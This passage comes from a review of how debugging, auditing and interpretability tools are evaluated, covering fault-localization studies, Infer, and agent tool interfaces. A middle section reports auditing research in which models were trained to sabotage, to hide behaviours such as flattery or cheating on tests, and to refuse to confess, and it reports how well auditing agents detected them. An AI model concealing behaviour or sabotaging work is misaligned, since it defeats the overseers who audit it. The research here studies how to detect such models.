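Neither whole-group difference was statistically significant, but the difference among the ten students who fixed both bugs was. Parnin and Orso conclude that the list helped experts with the easier task. They had also found a significant benefit for Tetris in an earlier run with 34 students, but repeated the experiment because of a flaw in the NanoXML ranking.

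The result for the ten successful students is weaker because the researchers picked them by their performance. To qualify, students in one group had to fix NanoXML without the list, while those in the other group could use it, so the two sets of successful students may have differed in skill. Among the students who worked on Tetris without the list, those classed as experts were slightly slower than the group as a whole.

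According to records of their clicks, most students jumped around the list instead of working down it in order. In 37% of their moves they skipped more than one position, and they often changed direction. Ten students clicked on the faulty line at some point, but only one then stopped using the tool, while the other nine continued for another ten minutes on average. Some may have been checking their diagnosis, but Parnin and Orso conclude that seeing the faulty line was usually not enough to understand the bug.

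Participants asked for the values of variables, the related tests and some reason why each line was on the list. They also wanted better ways to sort and search the list. The faulty NanoXML line was in 83rd place, but searching for "index", "colon", "prefix" or "substring" would have brought it into the top five. The right word is easier to pick once the bug is known, but some participants thought of "index" or "colon". A search box might therefore have helped them as much as a far more accurate ranking.

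Abreu (2022), who tried to commercialize a fault-localization tool, makes a similar complaint in *The Bumpy Road of Taking Automated Debugging to Industry*. Most such tools give no reason for ranking a line highly, and researchers usually evaluate them as if programmers would read down the list and recognize the bug on sight.

#### Moving the bug up and down the list

In a follow-up, ten new students used the list for both tasks. For half of them, the researchers moved the faulty Tetris line from 7th place to 35th and the faulty NanoXML line from 83rd to 16th. If rank mattered, these students should have been slower on Tetris and faster on NanoXML.

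| Average time (minutes:seconds) | Original ranks | Changed ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 10:12 (7th) | 12:36 (35th) |
| NanoXML | 15:12 (83rd) | 18:30 (16th) |

The students with the changed ranks took a little over 20% longer on both tasks, so they were probably just slower. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The follow-up is weak evidence about whether rank matters, because each group had only five people. With groups that small, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about two standard deviations. If times typically varied by five minutes from person to person, changing the bug's rank would have had to change the average time by about ten minutes, which is nearly the whole average time for Tetris. For an effect of one standard deviation, which is large by the standards of this field, the chance of detection is only about 29%.

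The change to the Tetris list may also have been less drastic than it sounds, because another line from the same function moved up from 8th place to 3rd, and four students used that line to find the bug.

### Simulated tools of different accuracy

*"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2016) reports a larger study of 36 professional programmers at two Chinese companies. Each programmer tried to fix four of 16 real bugs from four open-source projects. Two groups of 12 had a list of suspicious lines, and a third group had only the standard debugger.

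The researchers made the lists themselves instead of using a real fault-localization method. They shuffled lines that the program had run, then placed the faulty line in the top five for the "accurate" tool and between sixth and tenth for the "mediocre" tool. Both tools used the same interface, which closely followed the one from 2011 but showed only ten lines. Participants did not know which tool they had.

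| | Accurate | Mediocre | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 47 of 48 | 45 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average minutes per successful fix | 11.38 | 16.35 | 26.45 |

The averages leave out failed attempts, which makes the group without a tool look faster than it was. If each failure counted as 45 minutes, roughly the time the researchers suggested per bug, the averages would be about 12, 18 and 31 minutes.

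The two lists looked and worked the same, so apart from differences between the people in each group, the five-minute gap must come from the faulty line's place in the list. The experiment therefore estimates how much a more accurate method would help, without anyone having to build one. The estimate applies only to this kind of list. With a good search box, the time difference between third and eighth place might be much smaller.

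Comparing either tool with no tool is less precise, because people with a list also had clickable links and a short set of places to start. A third list of ten non-faulty lines from the program would have served as a placebo. In *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?*, Rößler (2012) proposed a study of student programmers that included random feedback for this purpose.

Xia and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰ for the accurate tool against no tool, which their test could not produce with only 12 people in each group. They must have counted each fix as an independent observation, although each person contributed up to four. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole benefit of having a tool, because the differences in time and success were large, but the gap between the accurate and mediocre tools is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.0015 suggests.

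The simulation also made the task easier than a real tool would. The faulty line was always among the ten, so participants never wasted time on a list without it. The other lines were random, whereas a real method's false leads are lines that failing tests tend to run, which may be harder to dismiss. But a false lead near the bug can help, as it did for the four Tetris participants.

#### Why the results differed from 2011

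Xia and colleagues concluded that the bug's rank in the list matters, while Parnin and Orso had found no sign that it does. Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to the two studies looking at different parts of the list. About three quarters of their participants with a tool checked the first five lines in order, but only a third checked the first six that way. A programmer who stops after a handful of lines will benefit if the bug moves from 8th to 3rd place, but not if it moves from 83rd to 16th. Xia and colleagues also point out that Parnin and Orso's groups were small.

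Showing only ten lines may also have contributed. The same limit in 2011 would have hidden the bug in three of the four rankings, so the two experiments overlap only in the ranking that put the bug in 7th place. A short list may also encourage people to keep going. One participant in 2011 abandoned the tool because the list was "too long" and lacked context, and a list of ten is easier to finish. Testing a ten-line and a hundred-line list, with the bug in eighth place in both, would show whether length itself matters.

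Other differences could matter too. The 2011 participants had a description of the failure, which helped them pick out relevant lines. The professionals in 2016 had only a failing test, so they may have needed the list more. The 2016 projects were also much larger. Xia and colleagues describe another study, which found that a ranking tool could slightly weaken students' ability to find faults in programs of 17 to 500 lines, which are short enough to simply read.

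#### Asking the programmer about values

*Enlightened Debugging* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) addressed the lack of context with a tool called Enlighten. It picks a suspicious step in the program, shows the values that went in and came out, and asks the programmer whether they are correct. It then uses the answer to update its scores and choose the next question.

Twenty-four students each tried to fix one bug with Enlighten and another with their usual debugging methods. Everyone fixed the two easier bugs, taking an average of 9.4 minutes with Enlighten and 15.5 minutes without it. On the two harder bugs, all 12 attempts with Enlighten succeeded, compared with 7 of 12 without it. For one of these, the NanoXML bug from 2011, all six students using Enlighten found the fault, in about nine minutes on average. Four of the six without it found the fault, in about 24 minutes on average.

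These gains are much larger than those from the plain list in 2011, but we can't credit them to the interface. Enlighten shows values that the list lacked, analyzes how they depend on each other, and learns from the user's answers. The students could also ask the researchers what parts of the code were supposed to do. The comparison group used ordinary debugging tools, so the study does not show how Enlighten compares with a ranked list or which of its features helped.

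### Separating information from colour

*An Empirical Study of Fault Localization for End-User Programmers* (Ruthruff, Burnett and Rothermel, 2005) varied a tool's information separately from its visual feedback. The researchers found no earlier work on fault localization that had done this. When users mark a spreadsheet value as right or wrong, the tool colours in red the cells that may contain the mistake, using darker shades for more suspicious cells.

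The study combined each of three kinds of information with each of three ways of turning it into shades. The first kind was a count of each cell's passed and failed tests. The second also accounted for which tests "blocked" others. The third, which needed the least computation, used only the cells that directly depended on the one being shaded. The mappings differed in their number of shades and in how dark a cell became after a single failure.

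Twenty people without programming experience tested two spreadsheets that contained faults. The researchers then replayed these tests through all nine combinations and calculated how much darker, on average, the coloured faulty cells were than the coloured correct ones. These are the results for one spreadsheet at the end of a debugging session.

| Information | Lightest shade after one failure | Second lightest | Third lightest |
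|---|---|---|---|
| Test counts | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Test counts with blocking | −0.12 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Directly dependent cells | 0.21 | 0.77 | 1.27 |

A higher number means the colours separated faulty cells from correct ones more clearly. Changing the mapping made more difference here than changing the information. The two also interacted, since blocking made simple test counts worse with the lightest starting shade but better with the other two. A study with only one mapping could therefore have found either that blocking helped or that it hurt.

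However, the outcome measured was a difference in colour, and nobody tested whether people found more faults. A mapping that spreads the same scores over a wider range of shades will increase that difference without separating the cells more reliably. This probably happened to some extent, because the standard deviations grew along with the averages (from 0.28 to 0.86 in the top row). Stronger contrast might still help users notice a suspicious cell, but it would also make a misleading colour more noticeable.

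Replaying the same tests made it possible to compare the nine combinations without hundreds of participants. But all the participants had originally worked with the same combination, and people who saw other colours might have tested different cells. The participants also made many mistakes. In the spreadsheet shown above, about 21% of the values they marked as correct were wrong, so the tool often used incorrect information.

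### The same warnings at a different time

Infer is a tool at Facebook that looks for bugs in code without running it. At first, it checked all of the company's Android code overnight and produced a list of problems. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of these to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them, but they acted on almost none of them. The team had expected better because it believed fewer than 20% of the warnings were false alarms.

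Infer then began posting its warnings as comments during code review, when colleagues check a change before it becomes part of the product. Developers fixed over 70% of the problems it reported this way, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms had not changed.

In this example, a good method failed because of how its output reached people, but the overnight list differed from the code review warnings in more than timing. During code review, Infer normally reported only problems that the new change had introduced, and the person who had just written the code received the warning. The overnight list also included old problems, sometimes in code that the recipient had never worked on. Facebook's developers said that switching to an unrelated problem took effort and that it was often unclear who should fix an old bug. Sending each day's new warnings overnight to the developers who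 had written the code would have helped to separate the effect of timing from that of relevance.

The comparison was also not a randomized experiment. Fixing a warning is not always valuable, since developers may change a line to satisfy the tool when the problem would never have affected anyone. Even so, an improvement from near zero to over 70% is too large to dismiss as random variation, and a laboratory study that required participants to look at every warning would probably not have detected it.

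### Recent tests of AI debugging aids

In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) gave 103 people one of four short Python programs to repair. Some saw Python's standard error message, and others saw one that a language model had rewritten as either brief advice or a longer explanation. People rated the rewritten messages, especially the brief ones, as easier to understand, but neither rewritten version significantly increased how many people fixed the bug or how quickly they fixed it.

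In one of the four programs, the standard message pointed to the wrong line, while the rewritten messages identified the right one. The shares below, calculated from the published results, show how much that program contributed.

| Bugs fixed | Standard message | Brief advice | Longer explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four programs | 60% | 71% | 73% |
| Without that program | 69% | 77% | 72% |

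Much of the apparent improvement came from the program where the rewriting also added information. The groups were too small for firm conclusions either way. Across all four programs, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of brief advice runs from about 11 percentage points worse to 34 points better.

Other studies have tested larger combinations of features. In *Time Travel* (2025), seven developers used a language model to search a project's history for the change that caused a bug. They reported spending 45.6% less time on debugging, but the sample was very small and the tool combined the model's analysis with a new interface. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) found some benefit on easier tasks, but programmers with a language model could also lose a lot of time following useless leads. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025),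 beginners rated a model's explanations of faults highly. Moraru and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat such ratings as evidence of better debugging.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Each bug in these experiments has a known location and at least one known fix, though other changes can also stop the failure. Some students in the 2011 study stopped the Tetris blocks from rising by changing the rotation code, although the original mistake was a wrong setting for the number of positions a square can have. Parnin and Orso regard this as patching the failure without correcting the fault. Rößler argues that a bug often has no single right location and that developers can fix it equally well in several places. But whichever fix they choose, they can rerun the failing test to see whether it passes.

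An account of how a model works often can't be checked against a known answer, the way a bug's location can be checked against a line number. If someone concludes that a language model answers a question by first identifying the state and then its capital, researchers can switch off the components involved and see whether the answer changes. If it does, that is good evidence that the components matter, but the result may fit several different accounts of what they do. A model's parts are also less clearly defined than a program's. Programmers can look up what a line of code does in the programming language's documentation, but the label on a model feature is usually someone's guess.

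Interpretability researchers can borrow the design of Xia and colleagues' study only when they already know the right answer, because they have to put it in a chosen place in a list, such as third or eighth. They could plant a fault, for example by training an image classifier to rely on a text tag, and then place the feature for that tag at different positions in the list. For behaviour that nobody planted, they may not know which features belong at the top, or whether a handful of features can explain the behaviour at all.

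An auditor may not have a failure to start from. Most of the debugging experiments gave participants a failing test or a description of what had gone wrong, and this helped them decide which lines to ignore. Infer's users had neither, so they were closer to auditors, but they could still read the code and judge whether a warning was correct. Someone who sees a suspicious feature in a language model often has no comparable way to check it.

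## When the tool's user is an AI agent

AI agents now carry out many audits of language models. In *Gram* (2026), Google DeepMind used an automated auditor to test, in 17 simulated scenarios, whether its Gemini models would sabotage their work. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods Anthropic uses before it releases a model. One person working with an auditing agent identified all three models the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

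An agent usually reads text rather than charts, but it still uses a tool through an interface. A designer writes the tool's description, decides how much each call returns and in what format, and may limit the number of calls. The surrounding instructions can matter too. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) concludes that an automated auditor's results can depend on the context it receives.

### AuditBench

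*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models with hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours included flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The researchers trained each behaviour into versions of Llama 3.3 70B, using conversations that demonstrated it for some and documents that described it for others. They then trained each model not to confess, using either SFT or KTO. KTO, which also penalized examples of confessions, made the models harder to audit.

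The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to at most ten guesses, and another AI judged whether any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran each condition 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs.

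Three of the tools were unusual ways of prompting. In text completion, the model continues raw text, such as a letter beginning "Dear". In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's response.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
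| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three prompting techniques were useless one prompt at a time but raised success by roughly 17 to 23 percentage points in batches.

However, the gain from the batches could come from convenience, from the number of responses or from better prompts. A second AI wrote 20 or 100 prompts for each batch, and the agent received all the responses at once. The responses did not count toward its 25,000-token limit, so it could see far more evidence. Unlike the agent's general instructions, the second AI's instructions also contained tips on effective prompts. Letting the agent run its own prompt 100 times with a single call would help to separate these explanations.

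The gain also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Among models trained on documents, batched text completion found 86.6% of the behaviours in those with SFT and 82.6% in those with KTO. The overall average of 58.0% implies only about 31% for models trained on conversations. This makes sense because continuing raw text resembles training on documents.

Five of the tools read or altered the model's internal activations. On document-trained models with SFT, these tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with KTO they lowered it by almost four points. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but were useful in some cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with autoencoder features and 1 of 16 without them. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the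 gain might be smaller on a new model.

### Why a good tool may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a tool's output in a single prompt and made ten guesses. In the other, a stronger AI that knew the hidden behaviour judged whether each piece of output was good evidence for it. Some tools that did well on these tests did not improve the investigator's results. The researchers call this the "tool-to-agent gap".

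Some of this gap may arise because the standalone tests count anything a tool reveals, while the investigator agent benefits only from what the agent would have missed in ordinary chat. For example, a tool that reveals flattery adds little if the model flatters the agent in every conversation.

The features were also presented differently. The standalone tests used autoencoder features from one prompt, "What is your goal?", while the investigator received features from 50 prompts in a single call and had to find the useful ones. The researchers had filtered out features about grammar and formatting, and tokens whose features had no common theme. But they chose the strictness of the second filter using a standalone test that judged each token separately, so a different setting might suit an agent that has to read everything together.

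Sheshadri and colleagues explored three explanations for the gap, which correspond to the first three rows below.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Did the researchers vary it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not use the tool enough | It never called text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it | Partly, by offering batches |
| The tool distracts the agent | Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them | Only by adding or removing the whole tool |
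| The agent misreads the evidence | It mistook a model's growing enthusiasm for excessive agreement with users | No |
| The output has a poor format | Filter settings changed how often the output contained strong evidence | Only in standalone tests |
| The output repeats what chat reveals | None reported | No |

The evidence for distraction is fairly good. With Petri's summaries, the agent detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them. The summaries seem to have drawn its attention toward some behaviours and away from others. Giving some agents summaries from an unrelated model would show how much harm comes from having extra text to read, whatever its content.

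The misreadings are harder to interpret because they come from selected examples. In one, an autoencoder listed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue that the model cheated on programming tests. The agent asked the model general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A clearer label might have helped, or a more capable agent might have inferred the cheating from the same label.

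### When a better format does not help

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether the format or the information was at fault, using behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called "randomNum" in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

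An agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that such an edit would change the behaviour substantially. It did this with no tool, with a sparse autoencoder, with an activation oracle (which answers questions about a model's activations), or with a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words). The scores below cover 1,294 possible edits. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the agent gave every edit that changed the behaviour substantially a higher probability than every edit that did not.

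| Agent | No tool | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the agents. The researchers then varied the interface for Claude Opus 4.8. They allowed two, five or ten tool calls, returned output for 16, 32 or 64 tokens at a time, and rewrote the instructions by hand. They also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better instructions and settings. For short conversations, they gave the agent every description from the natural-language autoencoder at once, so it did not have to choose where to look. None of these changes helped.

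Missing information explains these results better than a poor interface does. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly included the cause for only three. It contained weaker clues for 47% of them, but also for 30% of the edits that made little difference. Adding these clues to a prediction made from the conversation alone raised its score by 0.001, so they were almost entirely redundant. The percentages are approximate because an AI judge identified the clues.

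The output affected the agents' predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8 became more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not, but the overall score did not show either change.

Planted behaviours may be easier for these tools to reveal than natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues note that training a model to have one narrow behaviour often leaves odd concepts in its activations that appear nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, which the agent has already read. This could explain why *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found that the same kind of tool did help agents audit a deliberately misaligned model.

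The table also contains a case of moderation. The natural-language autoencoder barely affected two of the agents but lowered Gemini's score by 0.139.

### Earlier evidence from coding agents

Research on coding agents had already shown that the interface affects performance even when the model stays the same. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real software problems. The model solved 18.0% of them with a set of commands for searching, viewing and editing code, and 11.0% with an ordinary command line. The researchers then changed one part of the interface at a time.

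| Change to the interface | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| Search results one at a time instead of in a short list | 12.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| 30 lines of a file at a time instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| The whole file at once | 12.7% |
| No check for syntax errors after an edit | 15.0% |
| No editing command | 10.3% |
| Full history instead of only the last five outputs | 15.0% |

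If we treat the runs as independent, the difference between any two of these versions has a standard error of about three points. The six-point drop for search results is therefore fairly good evidence of a real effect, but a three-point drop could easily be chance.

The search result is especially relevant to presentation because the one-at-a-time version also showed the lines around each match, so a lack of information probably does not explain why it did worse. Yang and colleagues had modelled that version on the search functions in programmers' text editors. When there were many matches, the agent tended to go through all of them until it ran out of budget or reached the limit on how much text it could read.

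Later studies have tested other parts of the interface. In *HyperTool* (2026), removing the step that shortens tool output cut success on web-search tasks from 70% to 41%. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), shuffling the order of the tool descriptions substantially changed performance, even though the agent had the same information in both orders. The change was mainly on tasks where the tools were of little use. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) found that structured descriptions reduced errors in how an agent called its tools. But the agent completed no tasks with either kind of description, so the study could not show whether fewer errors led to more success.

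Other studies change the whole *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and their results vary widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of coding problems with one harness and 34% with another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested every combination of three models and three harnesses on 642 tasks. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success and the model 2.7%. These shares look small because most of the variation comes from individual tasks and chance. If about half the attempts succeeded, the shares would correspond to standard deviations of roughly 3 percentage points between harnesses and 8 between models.

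The choice of harness can also have a large effect on token use even when it has little effect on success. One of the three models, Kimi K3, used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with one harness and 1.3 million with another. An auditing agent with a fixed token budget could check about twice as many models with the second harness.

### Agents as test users

Agents make it much easier to compare presentations of a tool. The 13 conditions in AuditBench required about 11,600 investigations, far more than researchers could ask of human auditors. In an earlier auditing game, three of four human teams found a hidden objective, but people cannot repeat a game once they know the answer. An agent can start each run with no memory of the last one, so researchers can give it every version of a tool without practice affecting the results.

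Running one agent many times, though, is like testing one person many times. It measures how that agent responds, not how a large group of users would. Gemini's results with the natural-language autoencoder show that a single agent can be a misleading guide even to other agents.

Some researchers now design explanations for AI readers. In *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), coding agents repeatedly revised simple prediction models and the text that describes them. After each revision, GPT-4o read only the text and answered questions such as what the model would predict for a given input. The researchers kept 157 of their 200 tests out of this process to check whether the improvements were general. On these tests, one of the new models scored 0.71, compared with 0.17 for an existing model that made slightly more accurate predictions. We cannot tell how much of the difference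 came from the wording, because the coding agents could change the model and its description together.

Singh and colleagues replaced the usual tests on people with these automated ones, so their results do not show whether the new descriptions are clearer to people. Results for people and language models may differ because, as Yang and colleagues note, people can easily skip irrelevant text, whereas every word takes up some of a model's limited memory and can distract it. People also tire and misjudge areas and shades of colour, which a text-only test will not detect. An agent may easily use a twenty-term formula that most loan officers could not.

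None of these studies gave the same set of displays to both people and agents, so it is unclear how often the same format would be best for both. Agents could still help explain a poor result with people. If an agent can answer questions about a model with the text of a display but not without it, the display contains useful information, and a lack of information does not fully explain why people fail with it. If the agent also fails with the display, the information may be missing, or the agent may have overlooked it.

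## Experiments that separate method from presentation

An experiment has to vary a tool's information and its presentation independently to show which one makes the tool fail. In the loan study described earlier, VanNostrand and colleagues came close to this by crossing two types of counterfactual, points (one value for each feature) and regions (a range of values), with three displays (tables, sentences and number lines). The table below gives the average scores for the two types and the size of each effect.

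| Outcome | Points | Regions | Effect of type | Effect of presentation | Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (of 12) | 5.46 | 9.24 | 0.469 | 0.002 | 0.028 |
| Self-reported understanding (of 25) | 13.49 | 18.33 | 0.198 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| Confidence (of 4) | 1.31 | 2.17 | 0.147 | 0.001 | 0.048 |

The effect sizes are values of partial eta squared, the share of variation that one factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the others. For objective understanding, this share is 47% for type, with presentation and moderation excluded, and 0.2% for presentation. People with regions answered 3.8 more questions correctly, a gap of about 1.9 standard deviations.

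The researchers tested eight hypotheses, so they called a result significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/8, or 0.00625. The p-value for the effect of type on objective understanding was well below this threshold. The effect of presentation had a p-value of 0.75, but a high p-value alone does not show that the displays are equally good, because small studies can produce high p-values even when there is a real difference. The researchers so also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data. The results were 22 times as probable under a model without an effect of presentation as under a model with one. The published figures also imply that the averages for the three displays were within about a quarter of a question of each other, and that a true gap of a full question between any two is unlikely.

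Presentation affected speed. People took an average of 6.0 minutes with number lines, 7.0 with tables and 8.2 with sentences, though only the gap between number lines and sentences was statistically reliable. Slower participants did not understand more or less than faster ones.

The presentation format also changed how the type of counterfactual affected people's confidence, which the researchers measured by counting how often people chose "very likely" over "somewhat likely" when predicting four decisions. Regions made people more confident than points did when both appeared as sentences or tables, but not when both appeared on number lines (p = 0.92). A study that used only number lines would have found no difference in confidence between them.

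There is weaker evidence on whether the display changed how much regions improved objective understanding. The p-value of 0.03 missed the significance threshold, and the Bayes factor was only about 2 to 1 in favour of no change. With 42 people in each of the six groups, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two displays only if the benefit of regions differed by nearly 1.8 questions, almost half the average benefit.

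### Regions contain more information than points

Regions give more information than points, because a region shows how far each value can move before approval is no longer guaranteed. These results therefore do not show that only the content matters, regardless of how it is drawn.

The test questions about sensitive features depended on knowing where an attribute's approved range ended. To write them, the researchers took an approved application, moved one value close to the end of its approved range, and asked which attribute was most likely to lead to a rejection if changed slightly. People with regions could see the end of the range. People with points had to judge from the distance between each value and the suggested one, and 45 of 125 described relying on this closeness in their comments. Their average score on the whole test was 5.46, not far above the roughly 4.3 expected from random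 guessing. Redrawing a display can hardly help if it lacks the information needed for most of the answers.

The same software, FACET, produced both the point and the region counterfactuals. Once it has computed a region, showing only a point is a decision about what to select, so it is part of the presentation. The large effect of "type" could therefore be evidence that designers should show more of a method's output, rather than that one method is better than another.

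The small effect of presentation applies only to three carefully designed displays. All three marked current values in red and suggested ones in blue, listed features in alphabetical order and used the same page layout. This kept colour and order from becoming confounds, but it also removed many of the differences that make some displays worse than others. None of the three was a cluttered or badly labelled chart like those that confused participants in other studies. VanNostrand and colleagues acknowledge that their displays may not have been the best possible and that more varied ones might produce larger differences.

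### Other attempts to cross content and form

Another crossed experiment, with 280 online participants, compared LIME scores, rules and counterfactuals, each shown as text or graphics. Participants picked out the features a model had used to predict obesity or reoffending. For the obesity predictions, people given LIME scores or rules found more of the relevant features with text, while people given counterfactuals found more with graphics. Such moderation could reverse a ranking of methods, but the same pattern did not appear clearly for reoffending. The researchers ran 18 tests for moderation across their outcomes, and two gave p-values below 0.05, where chance alone would produce about one. With 20 people in each group, the finding needs repeating before a designer relies on it.

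VanNostrand and colleagues also describe *Visual, Textual or Hybrid* (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021), an experiment in which people used explanations to estimate how long articles take to read. Objective understanding was highest when the explanations combined text and visuals. The combination may have helped because the text and visuals clarified each other or because one contained facts the other lacked, so this result does not show that presentation alone made the difference.

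Crossing methods with formats can lose much of its benefit if a study leaves out one combination. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) compares SHAP with Occlusion-1, a method that measures how the predicted risk changes when one feature returns to a baseline value. Its conditions were a SHAP chart, an Occlusion-1 chart and an Occlusion-1 text. Comparing the two charts gives the effect of content, and comparing the two Occlusion-1 versions gives the effect of format. Without a SHAP text, readers cannot tell whether switching from chart to text would have affected SHAP in the same way. One planned comparison also merged the two Occlusion-1 groups, so it compared the SHAP chart with a mixture of charts and text.

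The comprehension question in that study had participants choose the correct description of a feature's percentage. The correct description for SHAP mentioned "different configurations of values for other features", while the one for Occlusion-1 described a simple change. A lower score with SHAP could also mean that its definition is harder to recognize, even if people can use its numbers equally well.

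### The rational benchmark

A fully crossed experiment shows which version did better, but not how much room for improvement was left. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each situation occurs, extracts all the information in a display, and always makes the choice with the best expected result. The *rational baseline* is this decision-maker's score without the display, and the *rational benchmark* is the score with it. The difference between them is the value of the information. When a study includes several displays, the ideal decision-maker's score with each one is that display's ceiling, and the paper uses "rational benchmark" only for the highest ceiling.

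Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. A reviewer scores a point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The baseline is to accept everything, which earns 70 points, or 0.70 per answer.

A tool now adds a warning flag that appears on 80% of the wrong answers (24 of 30) and 20% of the right ones (14 of 70). Among the 38 flagged answers, 24 are wrong, so an ideal reviewer rejects them all. Among the 62 without a flag, 56 are right, so the reviewer accepts those. The score is 24 + 56 = 80 points, or 0.80. The flag is therefore worth at most 0.10, and the performance of real users can be expressed as a share of that:

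*share captured = (users' score − baseline) / (benchmark − baseline)*

Users who score 0.72 with one display achieve 20% of the available gain, and users who score 0.78 with another achieve 80%. The table also includes a stronger flag and a flag that appears at random.

| | Weaker flag | Stronger flag | Random flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appears on wrong answers | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| Appears on right answers | 20% | 10% | 50% |
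| Ideal score | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Users capture 20% of the gain | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Users capture 80% of the gain | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

If researchers test the stronger flag only in the poor display and the weaker flag only in the good one, the weaker flag's users score higher, 0.78 to 0.74. They would no longer score higher if the poor display delivered more than 40% of the stronger flag's potential benefit. The random flag has no benefit to deliver in any display, and reviewers who followed it would fall to 0.50.

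#### Where the rest of the gain goes

Wu and colleagues also divide the loss into two parts, which call for different remedies. *Belief loss* occurs when people do not tell apart situations that the display shows differently. *Optimization loss* occurs when people tell the situations apart but make poor use of the difference.

To distinguish reviewers who miss a flag from those who underestimate what it means, researchers need to ask for more than a yes or no. They could ask reviewers to estimate the chance that each answer is wrong. Suppose one group says 30% whether or not an answer is flagged. This group has missed the flag, so a more noticeable design might help. Another group says 40% for flagged answers and 5% for the rest. Both groups accept every answer because none of their estimates exceeds 50%, so both score 0.70. But the second group has noticed the flag and underestimates what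 it means. Telling these reviewers that 63% of flagged answers are wrong would probably help them more than a brighter flag.

Wu and colleagues applied this analysis to an earlier experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, in which people used predicted arrival times to decide when to leave for a bus. Fernandes and colleagues had reported that, with the best display, about 80% of decisions earned at least 90% of the optimal payoff. But someone who ignored the display and always left at the same sensible time would have earned between 90% and 96% of the optimum, depending on the scenario. Most of the displays conveyed well over half of the available information. Participants lost more by choosing badly than by misreading the charts, which limits how much further chart redesign could help.

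### What the benchmark assumes

The benchmark depends on the *payoff*, the rule that scores each decision. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and a flag appears on 60% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. The flag contains some information, but most flagged answers are still right (28 of 46), so an ideal reviewer who gets one point per correct decision accepts them anyway, and the flag doesn't improve the score. If the reviewer loses two points for accepting a wrong answer and one for rejecting a right one, accepting everything loses 60 points, while rejecting only the flagged answers loses 52. Researchers who count all errors equally may therefore dismiss a method that would be useful where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

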